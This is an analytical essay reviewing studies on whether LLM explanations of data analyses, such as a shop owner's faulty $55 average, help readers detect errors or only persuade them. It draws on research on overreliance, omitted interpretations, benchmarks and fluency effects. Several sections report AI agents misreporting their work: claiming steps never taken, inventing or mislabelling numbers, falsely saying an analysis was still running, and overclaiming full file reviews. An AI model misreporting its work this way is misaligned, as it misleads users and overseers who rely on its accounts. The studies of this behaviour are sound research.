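When people who saw only an explanation overruled a wrong verdict from ChatGPT, their most common reason, in 40.7% of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then said that he died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in a Bronx cemetery. People who also had the passages mostly relied on those instead. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and a newer model may contradict itself less often, which would give readers fewer such clues.

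Two-sided explanations reduced overreliance, raising accuracy by 21 points over one-sided explanations when ChatGPT was wrong, but they also lowered accuracy by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. Both differences were statistically significant. Values of d′, which measures how well readers could tell when ChatGPT was right, were nearly identical for the two kinds of explanation, so readers became less inclined to follow ChatGPT without getting better at judging when to follow it. Two-sided explanations seemed to improve this judgment on the exam problems that Palod and colleagues used, but neither experiment was large enough to settle whether they do.

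Giving people both the passages and the explanation didn't clearly help either. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they presumably read the passages. They still caught fewer of ChatGPT's errors than people who had the passages alone, though this difference, too, may be due to chance. A bigger limitation is that no group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation. Some of the overreliance may come from the verdict itself, and the experiment didn't measure how much.

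### Explanations for people who distrust the AI

Explanations may help some readers and harm others. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with laypeople answering science questions (30 per condition) and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms (20 per condition). For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

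In the study, when doctors and the AI had disagreed, doctors with low trust in the AI rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when they trusted it less.

One group received a supporting explanation of three or four sentences when trust fell below 5. At these moments, rejection of right answers fell by 13–31%, depending on the task, and final decisions became 10–19% more accurate. Always showing the explanations did not help in the same way, and it made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

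Srinivasan and Thomason also added the rate of rejecting right answers to the rate of accepting wrong ones, and this total fell by 9–38%. Better discrimination could produce that drop, but so could a lower threshold for accepting answers. A very distrustful reader with a d′ of 1 might accept 31% of right answers and 7% of wrong ones, so the two error rates add up to 76%. If an explanation merely moves this reader's threshold to the midpoint, they accept 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones, and the total falls to 62%. The total falls because the reader had been rejecting too many answers, not because they got better at spotting errors.

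The same reasoning applies in reverse to people who trust the AI too much. When trust rose above 8, giving people reasons why the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance by 10–23%. A ten-second pause with no new information also reduced it.

The researchers ran a further test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people per condition, adapting the explanations to both low and high trust. When trust was low, people rejected 44.4% of right answers, down from 65.1%, and when trust was high, they accepted 42.4% of wrong answers, down from 56.4%. These are useful improvements, but persuasion alone could explain them if somebody knows which way each reader needs persuading.

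That condition is hard to meet in data analysis. The participants reported their trust after every problem, just after learning the right answer, but the shop owner may never learn that the $55 was wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason tried instead to infer trust from how people interacted with the AI, but couldn't do so reliably.

### Reasoning laid out for inspection

Another approach is to show the model's reasoning in a form that makes mistakes easy to find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning. They gave arithmetic, logic and fact-based problems to 50 participants recruited through class announcements. GPT-5 had solved every problem correctly in all six formats, and the researchers inserted a single mistake into some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

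| Format | Correct reasoning wrongly flagged | Inserted mistakes located | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Step by step | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Most common of several solutions | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

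Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on both measures, while the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst. The differences in wrongly flagged reasoning are tiny in absolute terms, since rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would correspond to two and five mistakes in 26 judgments. The gap in locating mistakes is more convincing, though the formats didn't all contain mistakes in the same problems.

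These numbers give some support to the view that explanations can expose errors. But Lim and colleagues asked people to look for a mistake, and each mistake was in a particular step that readers could compare with the problem or an earlier step. A shop owner reading a narration isn't told to look for a mistake, and the join that produced the $55 doesn't look like one when the narration mentions it.

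Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, went further and redesigned the reasoning so that users could check it more easily. Each step stated its goal, premises and intermediate result, and users could click on a step to see which earlier ones it depended on. In an experiment with 80 people, 37 saw this version and 43 saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Each person judged four of Llama 3.3's solutions to math word problems, two right and two wrong.

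People found the new version easier to use and more useful. They judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for ordinary reasoning, but the difference was not significant. Of the 37 people with the new version, 13 caught at least one wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary reasoning. Schröppel doesn't report accuracy separately for right and wrong solutions, but these counts and the overall accuracy limit what those figures could be.

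| Version | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned for checking | 89–100% | 65–76% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 80–100% | 44–64% |

In this sample, people accepted more wrong solutions when they saw the version designed to expose them. With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the design helped. The new version was about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out its advantages. That would fit the account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, since being able to check a text step by step is of little use if checking takes too long.

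### When accepting more is an improvement

Even if most explanations only persuade readers, without helping them tell right analyses from wrong ones, they might still be worth having when the system is usually right. If 100 of 1,000 analyses are wrong, and explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong analyses alike by 15 percentage points, readers accept 135 more right analyses and 15 more wrong ones. That is a net gain of 120 correct decisions, or 12 percentage points.

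In general, if a share e of the analyses is wrong and the explanation adds a points of acceptance to both kinds, the gain in correct decisions is

a(1 − e) − ae = a(1 − 2e)

In the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues, half of the analyses were wrong, so an equal rise in acceptance of correct and wrong analyses could not have improved accuracy. The same rise would have improved accuracy if most of the analyses had been correct.

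This formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and Srinivasan and Thomason point out that they needn't be. If a missed error costs k times as much as a needless rejection, the gain becomes

a[(1 − e) − ke]

and disappears when k = (1 − e)/e.

| Wrong analyses | Gain in correct decisions from 15 points of acceptance | Cost ratio at which the benefit disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 1 |
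| 25% | 7.5 points | 3 |
| 10% | 12 points | 9 |
| 5% | 13.5 points | 19 |
| 1% | 14.7 points | 99 |

At an error rate of 10%, the explanation does more harm than good if accepting a wrong analysis is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. An explanation that exposes errors avoids this problem. If it raised acceptance of right analyses by 15 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 15, the share of correct decisions would rise by 15 points at any error rate, and the explanation would help no matter how much worse one mistake was than the other.

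In the experiment by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT's explanation raised accuracy by 8 points compared with the passages when the explanation was right, and lowered it by 19 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a model with a different error rate, the explanation would lead to more correct decisions than the passages as long as the model was wrong less than about 30% of the time. With a model that was wrong 10% of the time, the advantage would be about 5 points, but it would disappear if a missed error did roughly four times as much harm as a needless rejection. These estimates leave out the minute and a half that the explanation saves on every claim.

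I think this is a good defence of persuasive explanations for answers that people use once, but it is much weaker for data analysis, because other people build on the results. If the shop owner rejects a correct average of $70, they have to ask again or pay someone to work it out, which might take an hour. If they accept the $55, they may use it to decide which orders get free delivery. Their accountant may put it into next year's forecast, and a bank may use that forecast to decide on a loan. The accountant and the bank never see the query, so they are even less likely than the owner to notice the mistake. If each use of the wrong figure does as much harm as one needless rejection, nine uses cancel the entire benefit at an error rate of 10%.

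Rejecting a correct figure delays the work that depends on it, but the owner can usually recover the figure by redoing the analysis, so the harm is limited. An undetected error does more and more harm as people build on it, until somebody finds it.

The average error rate can also mislead. A system that is wrong 10% of the time overall might almost never fail on simple totals but fail 40% of the time on questions that need a join. On those harder questions, if readers accepted 15 percentage points more of the right and wrong answers alike, correct decisions would rise by only 3 points. That gain would disappear if accepting a wrong answer were 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

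### Something to check against the data

The highlighted path helped because the maze was also on the screen, so anyone could check the path against its walls. The shop owner can check "I averaged 4 rows, which come from 2 orders" in the same way, by comparing the 2 with their own list of orders. Nobody can look through 40,000 orders by hand, but an owner who knows roughly how many there were can see that an average over 58,000 rows needs explaining. Unlike the blue line in the maze, a row count can expose a mistake that the system hasn't detected. Splitting a narration into smaller steps would help only if one step stated a fact like this that the owner could check.

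To reduce overreliance, then, an explanation of a data analysis must point to something the reader can check against the data with less effort than redoing the analysis. The check must also give a different result when the analysis is wrong. A narration might correctly state that the average covers orders from 1 to 30 November, and the owner could confirm this in seconds. But the query that returns $70 covers the same dates, so the check wouldn't reveal an error.

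## The case that the main danger is what an accurate description leaves out

Another view is that the main danger is what an accurate description leaves out, such as the repeated rows behind the $55. The main evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who found that current models rarely describe a query incorrectly but often leave out a choice that changes the result.

### How narration and computation come apart

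The table uses the shop's two November orders and four payments to show five ways narration can mislead. For the omitted choice, the owner instead asks, "What was the average payment on our November orders?"

| What goes wrong | Example of narration | Can the prose alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The prose repeats the request instead of describing the query | "The average November order was $55." | No |
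| The prose describes the query accurately, but the query answers another question | "I joined November orders to payments, then averaged order value. The result is $55." | Only to a reader who knows what a join does |
| The prose omits a choice | "The average payment on November orders was $35." | No |
| The prose reports a step that the system never carried out | "I removed repeated orders, then averaged order value. The result is $55." | No |
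| The prose draws a conclusion that the number doesn't support | "The average November order was $70, so instalments are attracting bigger orders." | Yes, if the reader asks "bigger than what?" |

The omitted choice is easy to miss even when the reader can see the data. The payments were $100, $20, $10 and $10, which average $35. But the system could also average the payments within each order first, which gives $100 and $13.33, and then average those two figures to get $56.67. An owner who pays a card fee on every payment wants the first average, while one who wants to know how much customers pay at a time, with each order counting equally, wants the second. The sentence in the table fits both calculations, so the reader can't tell from it which one the system used.

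Reporting a step that never happened does more harm to a suspicious reader than to a trusting one, because it removes the suspicion. An owner who had wondered about repeated orders would be relieved to read that the system had removed them, even if it had not. Dutta and Moharir (2026) warn of the same problem in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, using the example of a rationale that says trial accounts were excluded when the query includes them.

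Of the errors in an analysis, readers have the best chance of catching an unsupported conclusion, because they can see, for example, that a single average doesn't support a comparison. They lose that chance when the report gives the conclusion without the evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent (a system that writes and runs code over many steps) trying to fix a plugin that hung on startup. The agent tested the plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. This didn't show that the plugin would work with the real program, but the agent assured the user that it would start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt.

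### One request with two correct answers

Xu and colleagues measured how often models make a choice without mentioning it. Their main example is a request for the "average rental price per day" of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices, $3 and $1, gives $2.00. Dividing the average price of $6 by the average rental period of four days gives $1.50.

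Both calculations are reasonable, but the choice between them can reverse a conclusion. In the database the researchers used, G-rated films cost more per day than PG and R films by the first method and less by the second, though the margins are small.

People also leave choices in their analyses unstated. Xu and colleagues cite an influential study of public debt that averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so a single year from New Zealand counted as much as decades from another country. With corrected data and every year counted equally, average growth in countries with high debt was 2.2% a year, not −0.1%. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) examined 420 claims from 20 published papers that AI agents had failed to reproduce. For 47 of them, the paper and its documentation allowed more than one analysis.

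The test has 204 sets of three requests. In each set, two specific requests ask for one interpretation each, and an open request leaves the choice to the model, but the requests are otherwise identical. A model wrote them, using kinds of choices that had made models fail on two benchmarks, BIRD and Spider. Two authors then read 307 candidate sets without seeing any results and kept the 232 in which a reasonable analyst could mean either interpretation. Removing the kinds of choice that benchmark authors almost always settle the same way left 204. Most of these concern what level to average at, whether to count rows or distinct things, whether a cutoff includes its own value, what to do with missing data, and whether to return all tied results.

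The researchers scored the SQL by running it and comparing its output with a reference query's. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the four models tested, judged the prose.

| Measure | Range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Specific requests answered correctly | 80–98% |
| Both interpretations returned for an open request, when the model could compute both | 15–58% |
| Choice named in the response to an open request | 38–70% |
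| Stated interpretation matched the SQL | 99–100% |

The models could usually do either calculation, but they often returned only one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both in 58% of the sets where it could do both, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. In 72–94% of the sets where a model missed an interpretation, it computed that interpretation correctly when asked directly. The two interpretations gave different results in every set, so a model that returned only one left out a different answer.

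Even these rates overstate how well the models do. In most of the sets about cutoffs, the open request gives a value "as the cutoff" without saying whether to include it, wording that nearly prompts the model to raise the question. Haiku returned both interpretations in 33 of the 42 sets of this kind that it could compute (one concerned negation instead), so its rate on the other sets was probably below 20%. Ties were much harder, because nothing in the request indicates a choice when, for example, two films share the highest price and the query returns only one. No model returned both interpretations for more than one set about ties.

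Some responses named the choice but gave only one answer. Depending on the model, this happened in 10–65% of the sets where it named the choice and could compute both interpretations. The shop owner learns from such a warning that another calculation exists, but not whether it would change the figure by a cent or by $20.

The models omitted real choices but rarely raised false alarms. When the request settled the choice, each model called it open in at most one of 204 responses. A model that raised doubts everywhere would have reported more of the real choices, but readers would soon have learned to skip its warnings.

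The 99–100% match separates this problem from dishonest narration. All four models answered the film request by averaging the films' daily prices. If a model describes that calculation, its description is true, and a reader who compares it with the SQL will find nothing wrong but still won't learn about the $1.50.

The experiment may understate the problem in ordinary use, because the prompt included instructions to state important assumptions and give SQL for other interpretations. An assistant without these instructions would probably report fewer choices. The match rate may also overstate how useful the statements are. A sentence like "I averaged the rental price per day" fits both queries, and the model acting as judge might have counted it as a match. Each task was a single query, though often with several stages, and each set tested only one choice.

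The study also had no human readers, so its results on how often models leave out an interpretation don't show whether people would notice a second one or pick the one they meant. Xu and colleagues list a study of how analysts act on reported choices as future work.

### Why benchmarks reward the omission

Developers have had little reason to fix this, because standard benchmarks accept only one answer per question. On BIRD's North Bohemia question, a model that returns 55 accounts instead of 2,260 joined rows gets no credit, even if it explains the difference.

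Xu and colleagues treat the two numbers as two interpretations, which is generous to BIRD, because the 2,260 looks more like the kind of mistake that produced the shop's $55. It is often hard to tell an open choice from a plain error, and readers can't notice either one if the narration leaves out what the query counted.

The four models scored 25% against BIRD's reference answers on 79 questions for which two of the authors accepted another interpretation as valid, and 57% when either interpretation counted. Mistaken reference answers may explain part of that gap, but either way the benchmark marks a defensible answer wrong.

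Among 664 BIRD questions that left a choice of interpretation open, the other interpretation changed the answer in 156, or 23%. A system that warned about all 664 would waste the reader's time on most of them. Since the system can run both queries, it could mention only the choices that change the result.

### Whether longer reports match the code

Other evidence suggests that descriptions are less reliable than the 99–100% figure, even for single queries. Dutta and Moharir asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to summarize the operations it planned to use before writing SQL for 100 BIRD questions. Of the queries it wrote, 83% ran, but only 67% passed an automatic check that the answer followed from the query and the summary. When Haiku wrote no summary, 84% ran and 84% passed. About one in five of the queries that ran therefore seem to have disagreed with their summaries.

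It may be easier to depart from a plan than to get a description wrong, which could explain part of the difference from Xu and colleagues' results. The automatic checks may also have been too strict, since a related check rejected the computation behind 13 of Haiku's 22 correct answers in this condition.

Long analyses give a model far more to misreport. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine AI agents each wrote 15 papers following up on recent research in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

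In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) broke these verdicts down into individual criteria. The papers failed 52% of the criteria on whether the text matched the code, and 38% of those on whether numbers traced back to recorded results. Typical failures were small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine. The papers failed about 1% of the criteria for outright cheating, such as typing results directly into the code.

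The 52% isn't directly comparable with the 99–100%, because one criterion can cover many statements. If each statement in a report has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a report with 100 statements has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. But this effect is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because each criterion would have to cover about 73 such statements to fail 52% of the time.

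Failure rates varied widely by agent. GPT-6 Astra's papers failed none of the criteria on matching text to code, while the failure rate was 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 28% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 56–84% for the other six agents. The judge was also GPT-6 Astra, which makes its perfect score a little suspicious. However, when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again, it also rated those by OpenAI's agents the cleanest. Claude was more lenient overall, passing 12 of the 30 on integrity where GPT-6 Astra passed 6, so the exact failure rates depend on the judge.

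### Real numbers in the wrong place

The main problem was mislabelled numbers rather than invented ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 did appear in the agent's files, but as the result of something else. One paper presented a standard deviation as an average error, and another presented the result of a single run as an average over three.

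Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, found a similar pattern when three agents answered questions about company filings. When asked how many shares of a games company the Point72 group held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in a filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. Depending on the agent, 67.5–81.8% of the claims that failed at least one check had digits or arithmetic that matched the source but described the wrong thing. Some of these errors probably arose because the agents' search tool hadn't found the right documents.

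These results show that a shop owner can't verify the $55 just by finding it in the results table under the narration. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, a program that only checked whether a number appeared in the agent's files accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 did better when it compared each number with the three best-matching entries from the files, but it still accepted 19 of the 53.

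Some agents do report work that never happened. In *VIDEE* (2025), Claude Code didn't run the code it had written in three of six text-analysis sessions, but presented findings anyway, including a made-up count of 156 mentions of Anthony Fauci. Six sessions is a tiny sample, and the system is an older one. *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on microscope images, has a more recent case. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to analyse 96 samples, then stopped after saying that the analysis was still running and that it would deliver the results automatically, when in fact nothing was running. In another case, it delivered a report that contradicted the accompanying table.

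An agent can also introduce a new number while writing its report. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report in which the small model gpt-5-mini put the energy use of a slimmed-down neural network at about 596 picojoules. The report claimed an energy saving, but the agent's calculation had given 1191.4 picojoules, the same as for the original network. The agent halved that figure when writing the report because it assumed the computer would skip the removed parts.

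### Omission in longer reports

Longer reports contain omissions as well as errors. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared how well readers could answer questions about a coding task from the agent's report and from the full record of its work. For three agents, accuracy was 39 to 49 percentage points lower with the report, and omissions contributed most to the gap, more than misleading statements did. Some omission was inevitable because, in one part of the study, the reports were less than 2% as long as the records. The gap therefore doesn't measure how often an agent left out something its user needed.

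*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested a more clearly harmful omission. Agents had to review a set of files, and in 67.9% of runs they left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. The runs that overclaimed were more likely to miss planted defects than runs that opened every file. A user who saw only the report could not have told these two kinds of run apart.

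The same is true of wrong results in data analysis. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 1,054 data-analysis tasks attempted by DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own work. The agent scored zero on 580 of them, and in 405 of those cases (38% of all tasks) it delivered a normal-looking result without reporting a failure. A different design, which checked the analysis while it was running, reduced the 405 cases to 289.

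Readers therefore cannot assume that a long analysis is described accurately. The claim that omission is the main danger holds best for single queries by current models. As agents become more accurate, most of the remaining risk in long reports may also come from what they leave out.

One way to make a description accurate is to record sources while writing it. In *ScientistOne* (2026), an AI research system tags every sentence that contains a number with the log line the number came from. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers (98.1%) matched their log lines to within 5%. But this check compares only the numbers, so a single run's result described as an average would still pass.

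### Deciding first, then answering each interpretation

Xu and colleagues propose a remedy for omitted choices that doesn't need a better model. Their method, Decide-then-answer, has four steps:

1. The model lists the possible interpretations of the request and writes each one out as a full request.
2. If it finds only one, it answers that request. Otherwise it answers up to four, each in a separate call so that no answer influences another.
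3. The system runs every query, drops the ones that fail and merges identical results.
4. The user sees the first answer, with the others as alternatives.

The researchers tested the method with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol on 111 of their request sets and on 90 ambiguous questions from AMBROSIA, a benchmark by other researchers. The table combines the two models' results.

| Method | Open requests that got every interpretation | AMBROSIA questions that got every interpretation |
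|---|---|---|
| One answer with a stated interpretation | 0% | 9% |
| One call that may return several queries | 50% | 24% |
| Decide-then-answer | 63% | 38% |

The paper reports gains of 63 and 29 points over a single answer, which is what current products give when they answer at all. The 63-point gain is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that returns one query can't return two interpretations and was bound to score zero. Compared with one call that may return several queries, the method gains 13 to 14 points. It makes roughly three calls instead of one and doesn't lose accuracy on clear requests. It still misses an interpretation in more than a third of the open requests.

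Some products ask the user to clarify instead. Cortex Analyst, a data assistant from the software company Snowflake, declines questions it classifies as ambiguous and suggests alternatives. In a simulation, Decide-then-answer needed 35 to 41 fewer user messages per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question. But the simulated user always knew which interpretation they meant and recognized it when they saw it. Real users may realize they had never considered which interpretation they meant.

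Once the user has chosen an interpretation, the system should keep the original request and add the choice as one sentence. This gave the right result for 80.7% of interpretations. Having a model rewrite the request, as many products do, lowered the rate by 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points, usually because the rewrite dropped another requirement, such as a formula or a column.

The remedy wouldn't have prevented the incorrect $55 average. "What was the average value of our November orders?" has one sensible meaning, so the first step would probably find a single interpretation, and the system could still answer it with the faulty join. The remedy would help with the average payment, because the shop owner would see $35 and $56.67 side by side and could ask why they differ.

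Showing both figures can alert a reader to the second calculation, which a better narration of the first can't do. Experiments on explanations usually sort AI answers into right and wrong ones and test whether readers can tell them apart. For an open request, whether an answer is right depends on what the reader meant. The $35 is right for an owner who pays card fees and wrong for one who wants each order to count equally, although the query and the narration are the same for both. A precise statement of the method helps a reader who already has the other calculation in mind. An owner who doesn't can confirm that there were four payments, that they add up to $140 and that a quarter of $140 is $35. A fuller account of this calculation would give that owner more true facts to confirm, but none would lead to $56.67.

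## Whether length, confidence and polish persuade on their own

Readers may respond to a narration's form, meaning its length, confidence and polish, as much as to its facts. If form persuades by itself, a well-written paragraph makes the $55 easier to believe whatever facts it contains, and choosing better facts will have a limited effect. Most experiments can't test this because adding an explanation adds both form and content. The most useful experiments keep the AI's answer fixed and change how the text presents it.

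### Three findings that predate chatbots

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information, and they tend to treat it as a sign of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which stood out, and others were in colours like yellow, which were harder to read. Students judged the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones more often. Colour had no bearing on whether the statements were true, so the difference came from form alone.

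The colour effect is also small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process, raises its apparent truth by about half a standard deviation. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* reports that several later studies found the colour effect again, and describes a hypothesis that it comes from an unexpected switch from text that is hard to read to text that is easy. If that is right, polish may matter less in everyday use than in experiments, because nearly everything a chatbot writes reads smoothly and there is no switch to notice.

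People can also learn to distrust information that is easy to process. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate ease with falseness. They found the usual link between ease and truth harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour. But such learning requires feedback, which the shop owner seldom gets.

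A reason can also persuade people when it has no content. In the best known of three field experiments in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier and gave a real reason, no reason, or the empty reason that they had to make copies. The empty reason worked about as well as the real one when the job was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was large.

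"The average November order was $55" is a similarly empty explanation, and it might reassure the owner just by being there. The exception for large jobs suggests that people pay more attention to a reason when agreeing will inconvenience them. Accepting a number causes no inconvenience at the time, so readers may pay as little attention to the reason as people did with the small job.

This experiment is more famous than it is well tested. A blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), counted 1,514 citations, including recent ones that repeated the finding without scepticism. It also identified a partial replication with a different conclusion, Folkes (1985), *Mindlessness or mindfulness*. In the first study of that paper, experimenters approached 82 people at copying machines. Whether people agreed depended on which reason they heard, so they must have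 taken in at least some of its content. An empty reason may sometimes be enough, but that doesn't mean people ignore reasons in general.

A third possibility is that irrelevant technical detail makes a poor explanation more satisfying. In 2008, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with an irrelevant remark about the brain. Non-experts found the bad explanations more satisfying with the remark, while neuroscience experts did not. Later experiments found the same effect, including with detail from other sciences. To a shop owner, "I joined November orders to payments" may sound like this kind of detail. But participants rated how satisfying the explanations were, and people can find an explanation satisfying without acting on it.

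### Longer explanations of the same answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence on whether form persuades in text written by language models, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). In the experiment that varied the text, 179 US residents each saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The models were right on 50–63% of the questions.

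The researchers had each explanation written in nine versions, combining three lengths with three stated levels of model certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure"). Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest versions, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the level of certainty.

All nine versions gave the same answer to the same question. Each person saw a question only once, but across participants every version appeared about equally often. So if people were more confident after reading the long version, it couldn't be because long explanations accompanied easier questions or better answers. That could be the reason in a comparison of whatever long and short explanations a chatbot happens to produce.

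Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, with a Bayes factor of 25. That means the data were 25 times as likely if length had an effect as if it had none. Short explanations made people more confident than the nine-word versions, with a Bayes factor above 100. A large Bayes factor is strong evidence that an effect exists, but it doesn't imply that the effect is large.

Longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. This averaged 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions, which roughly correspond to d′ values of 0.14 and 0.25. The Bayes factor for a difference was 0.23, which is moderate evidence that there was none. The extra text therefore seems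 to have raised confidence in right and wrong answers by similar amounts, which is consistent with a lower threshold for acceptance.

Most participants knew little about the exam questions, so they are reasonably comparable to the shop owner. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, but the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

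The experiment doesn't completely isolate length. A 115-word explanation usually contains more reasons than a 34-word one, so readers may have responded to the extra reasons rather than the extra words. Testing length alone would require padding an explanation with sentences that add nothing. The practical result for a designer is the same either way, because asking a model for longer explanations made readers more confident without improving their judgment.

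### Saying how sure the answer is

Stated certainty also had a strong effect. Participants' confidence rose from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" and again from "somewhat sure" to "sure", with Bayes factors above 100 for both steps in all three groups. But the content of the explanations sometimes changed along with the tone. For example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Readers of this version therefore saw a bad argument against the right answer as well as a hesitant tone.

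Unlike length, stated certainty can be informative, because a model's internal confidence is often lower for answers that are less likely to be right. The researchers measured internal confidence as the probability the model assigned to its own answer. The table compares how well this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with how well 122 participants in an earlier experiment did so after reading the model's default explanations. The d′ values are converted from the paper's figures.

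| Model | d′ of the model's internal confidence | d′ of people reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 0.33 |

The default explanations conveyed little of the models' internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that sounds sure only when its internal confidence is high, by keeping only the ratings where the tone happened to match the model's confidence. In those ratings, participants distinguished the AI's right answers from its wrong ones better than with the default explanations. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, presumably because knowing that the AI might be wrong doesn't supply the right answer.

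Knowing that the AI might be wrong would still help the shop owner a lot, because they could ask somebody to check the figure. But matching the tone to the model's confidence would cast doubt on the $55 only if the model had low confidence in the join. If it had full confidence in the faulty query, it would report the result in an equally confident tone, which would make the error more convincing.

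### Confident wording and missing steps

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, varied tone by changing individual words, which alters the content less. They showed each of 800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its verdict. The wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely") or confident ("definitely", "without doubt").

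Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants first reported whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The d′ values below compare each type of flaw with sound reasoning, using the formula given earlier.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | d′ | Agreement | Trust |
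|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People missed about 60% of the omissions but only about a third of the contradictions and inventions. To spot an omission, a reader has to know what should have been there. The result supports the view that omissions are especially dangerous, though the researchers note that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state.

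When people missed a flaw, they trusted the system almost as much as when there was none. In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, the participant both missed it and gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust. The figure was 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for inventions, mostly because people missed more omissions. Among those who missed a flaw, about 45% gave high ratings when the flaw was an omission, 47% when it was a contradiction and 39% when it was an invention.

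A confident tone made people report errors less often, in 40.5% of cases compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Agreement and trust barely changed. Park and colleagues conclude that confidence suppresses scrutiny, but these rates appear to include sound explanations as well as flawed ones, because they average 46% and people reported an error in about 58% of the flawed explanations. The figures therefore don't establish that confidence made people worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. It may have made them less willing to report an error whether or not the reasoning was flawed.

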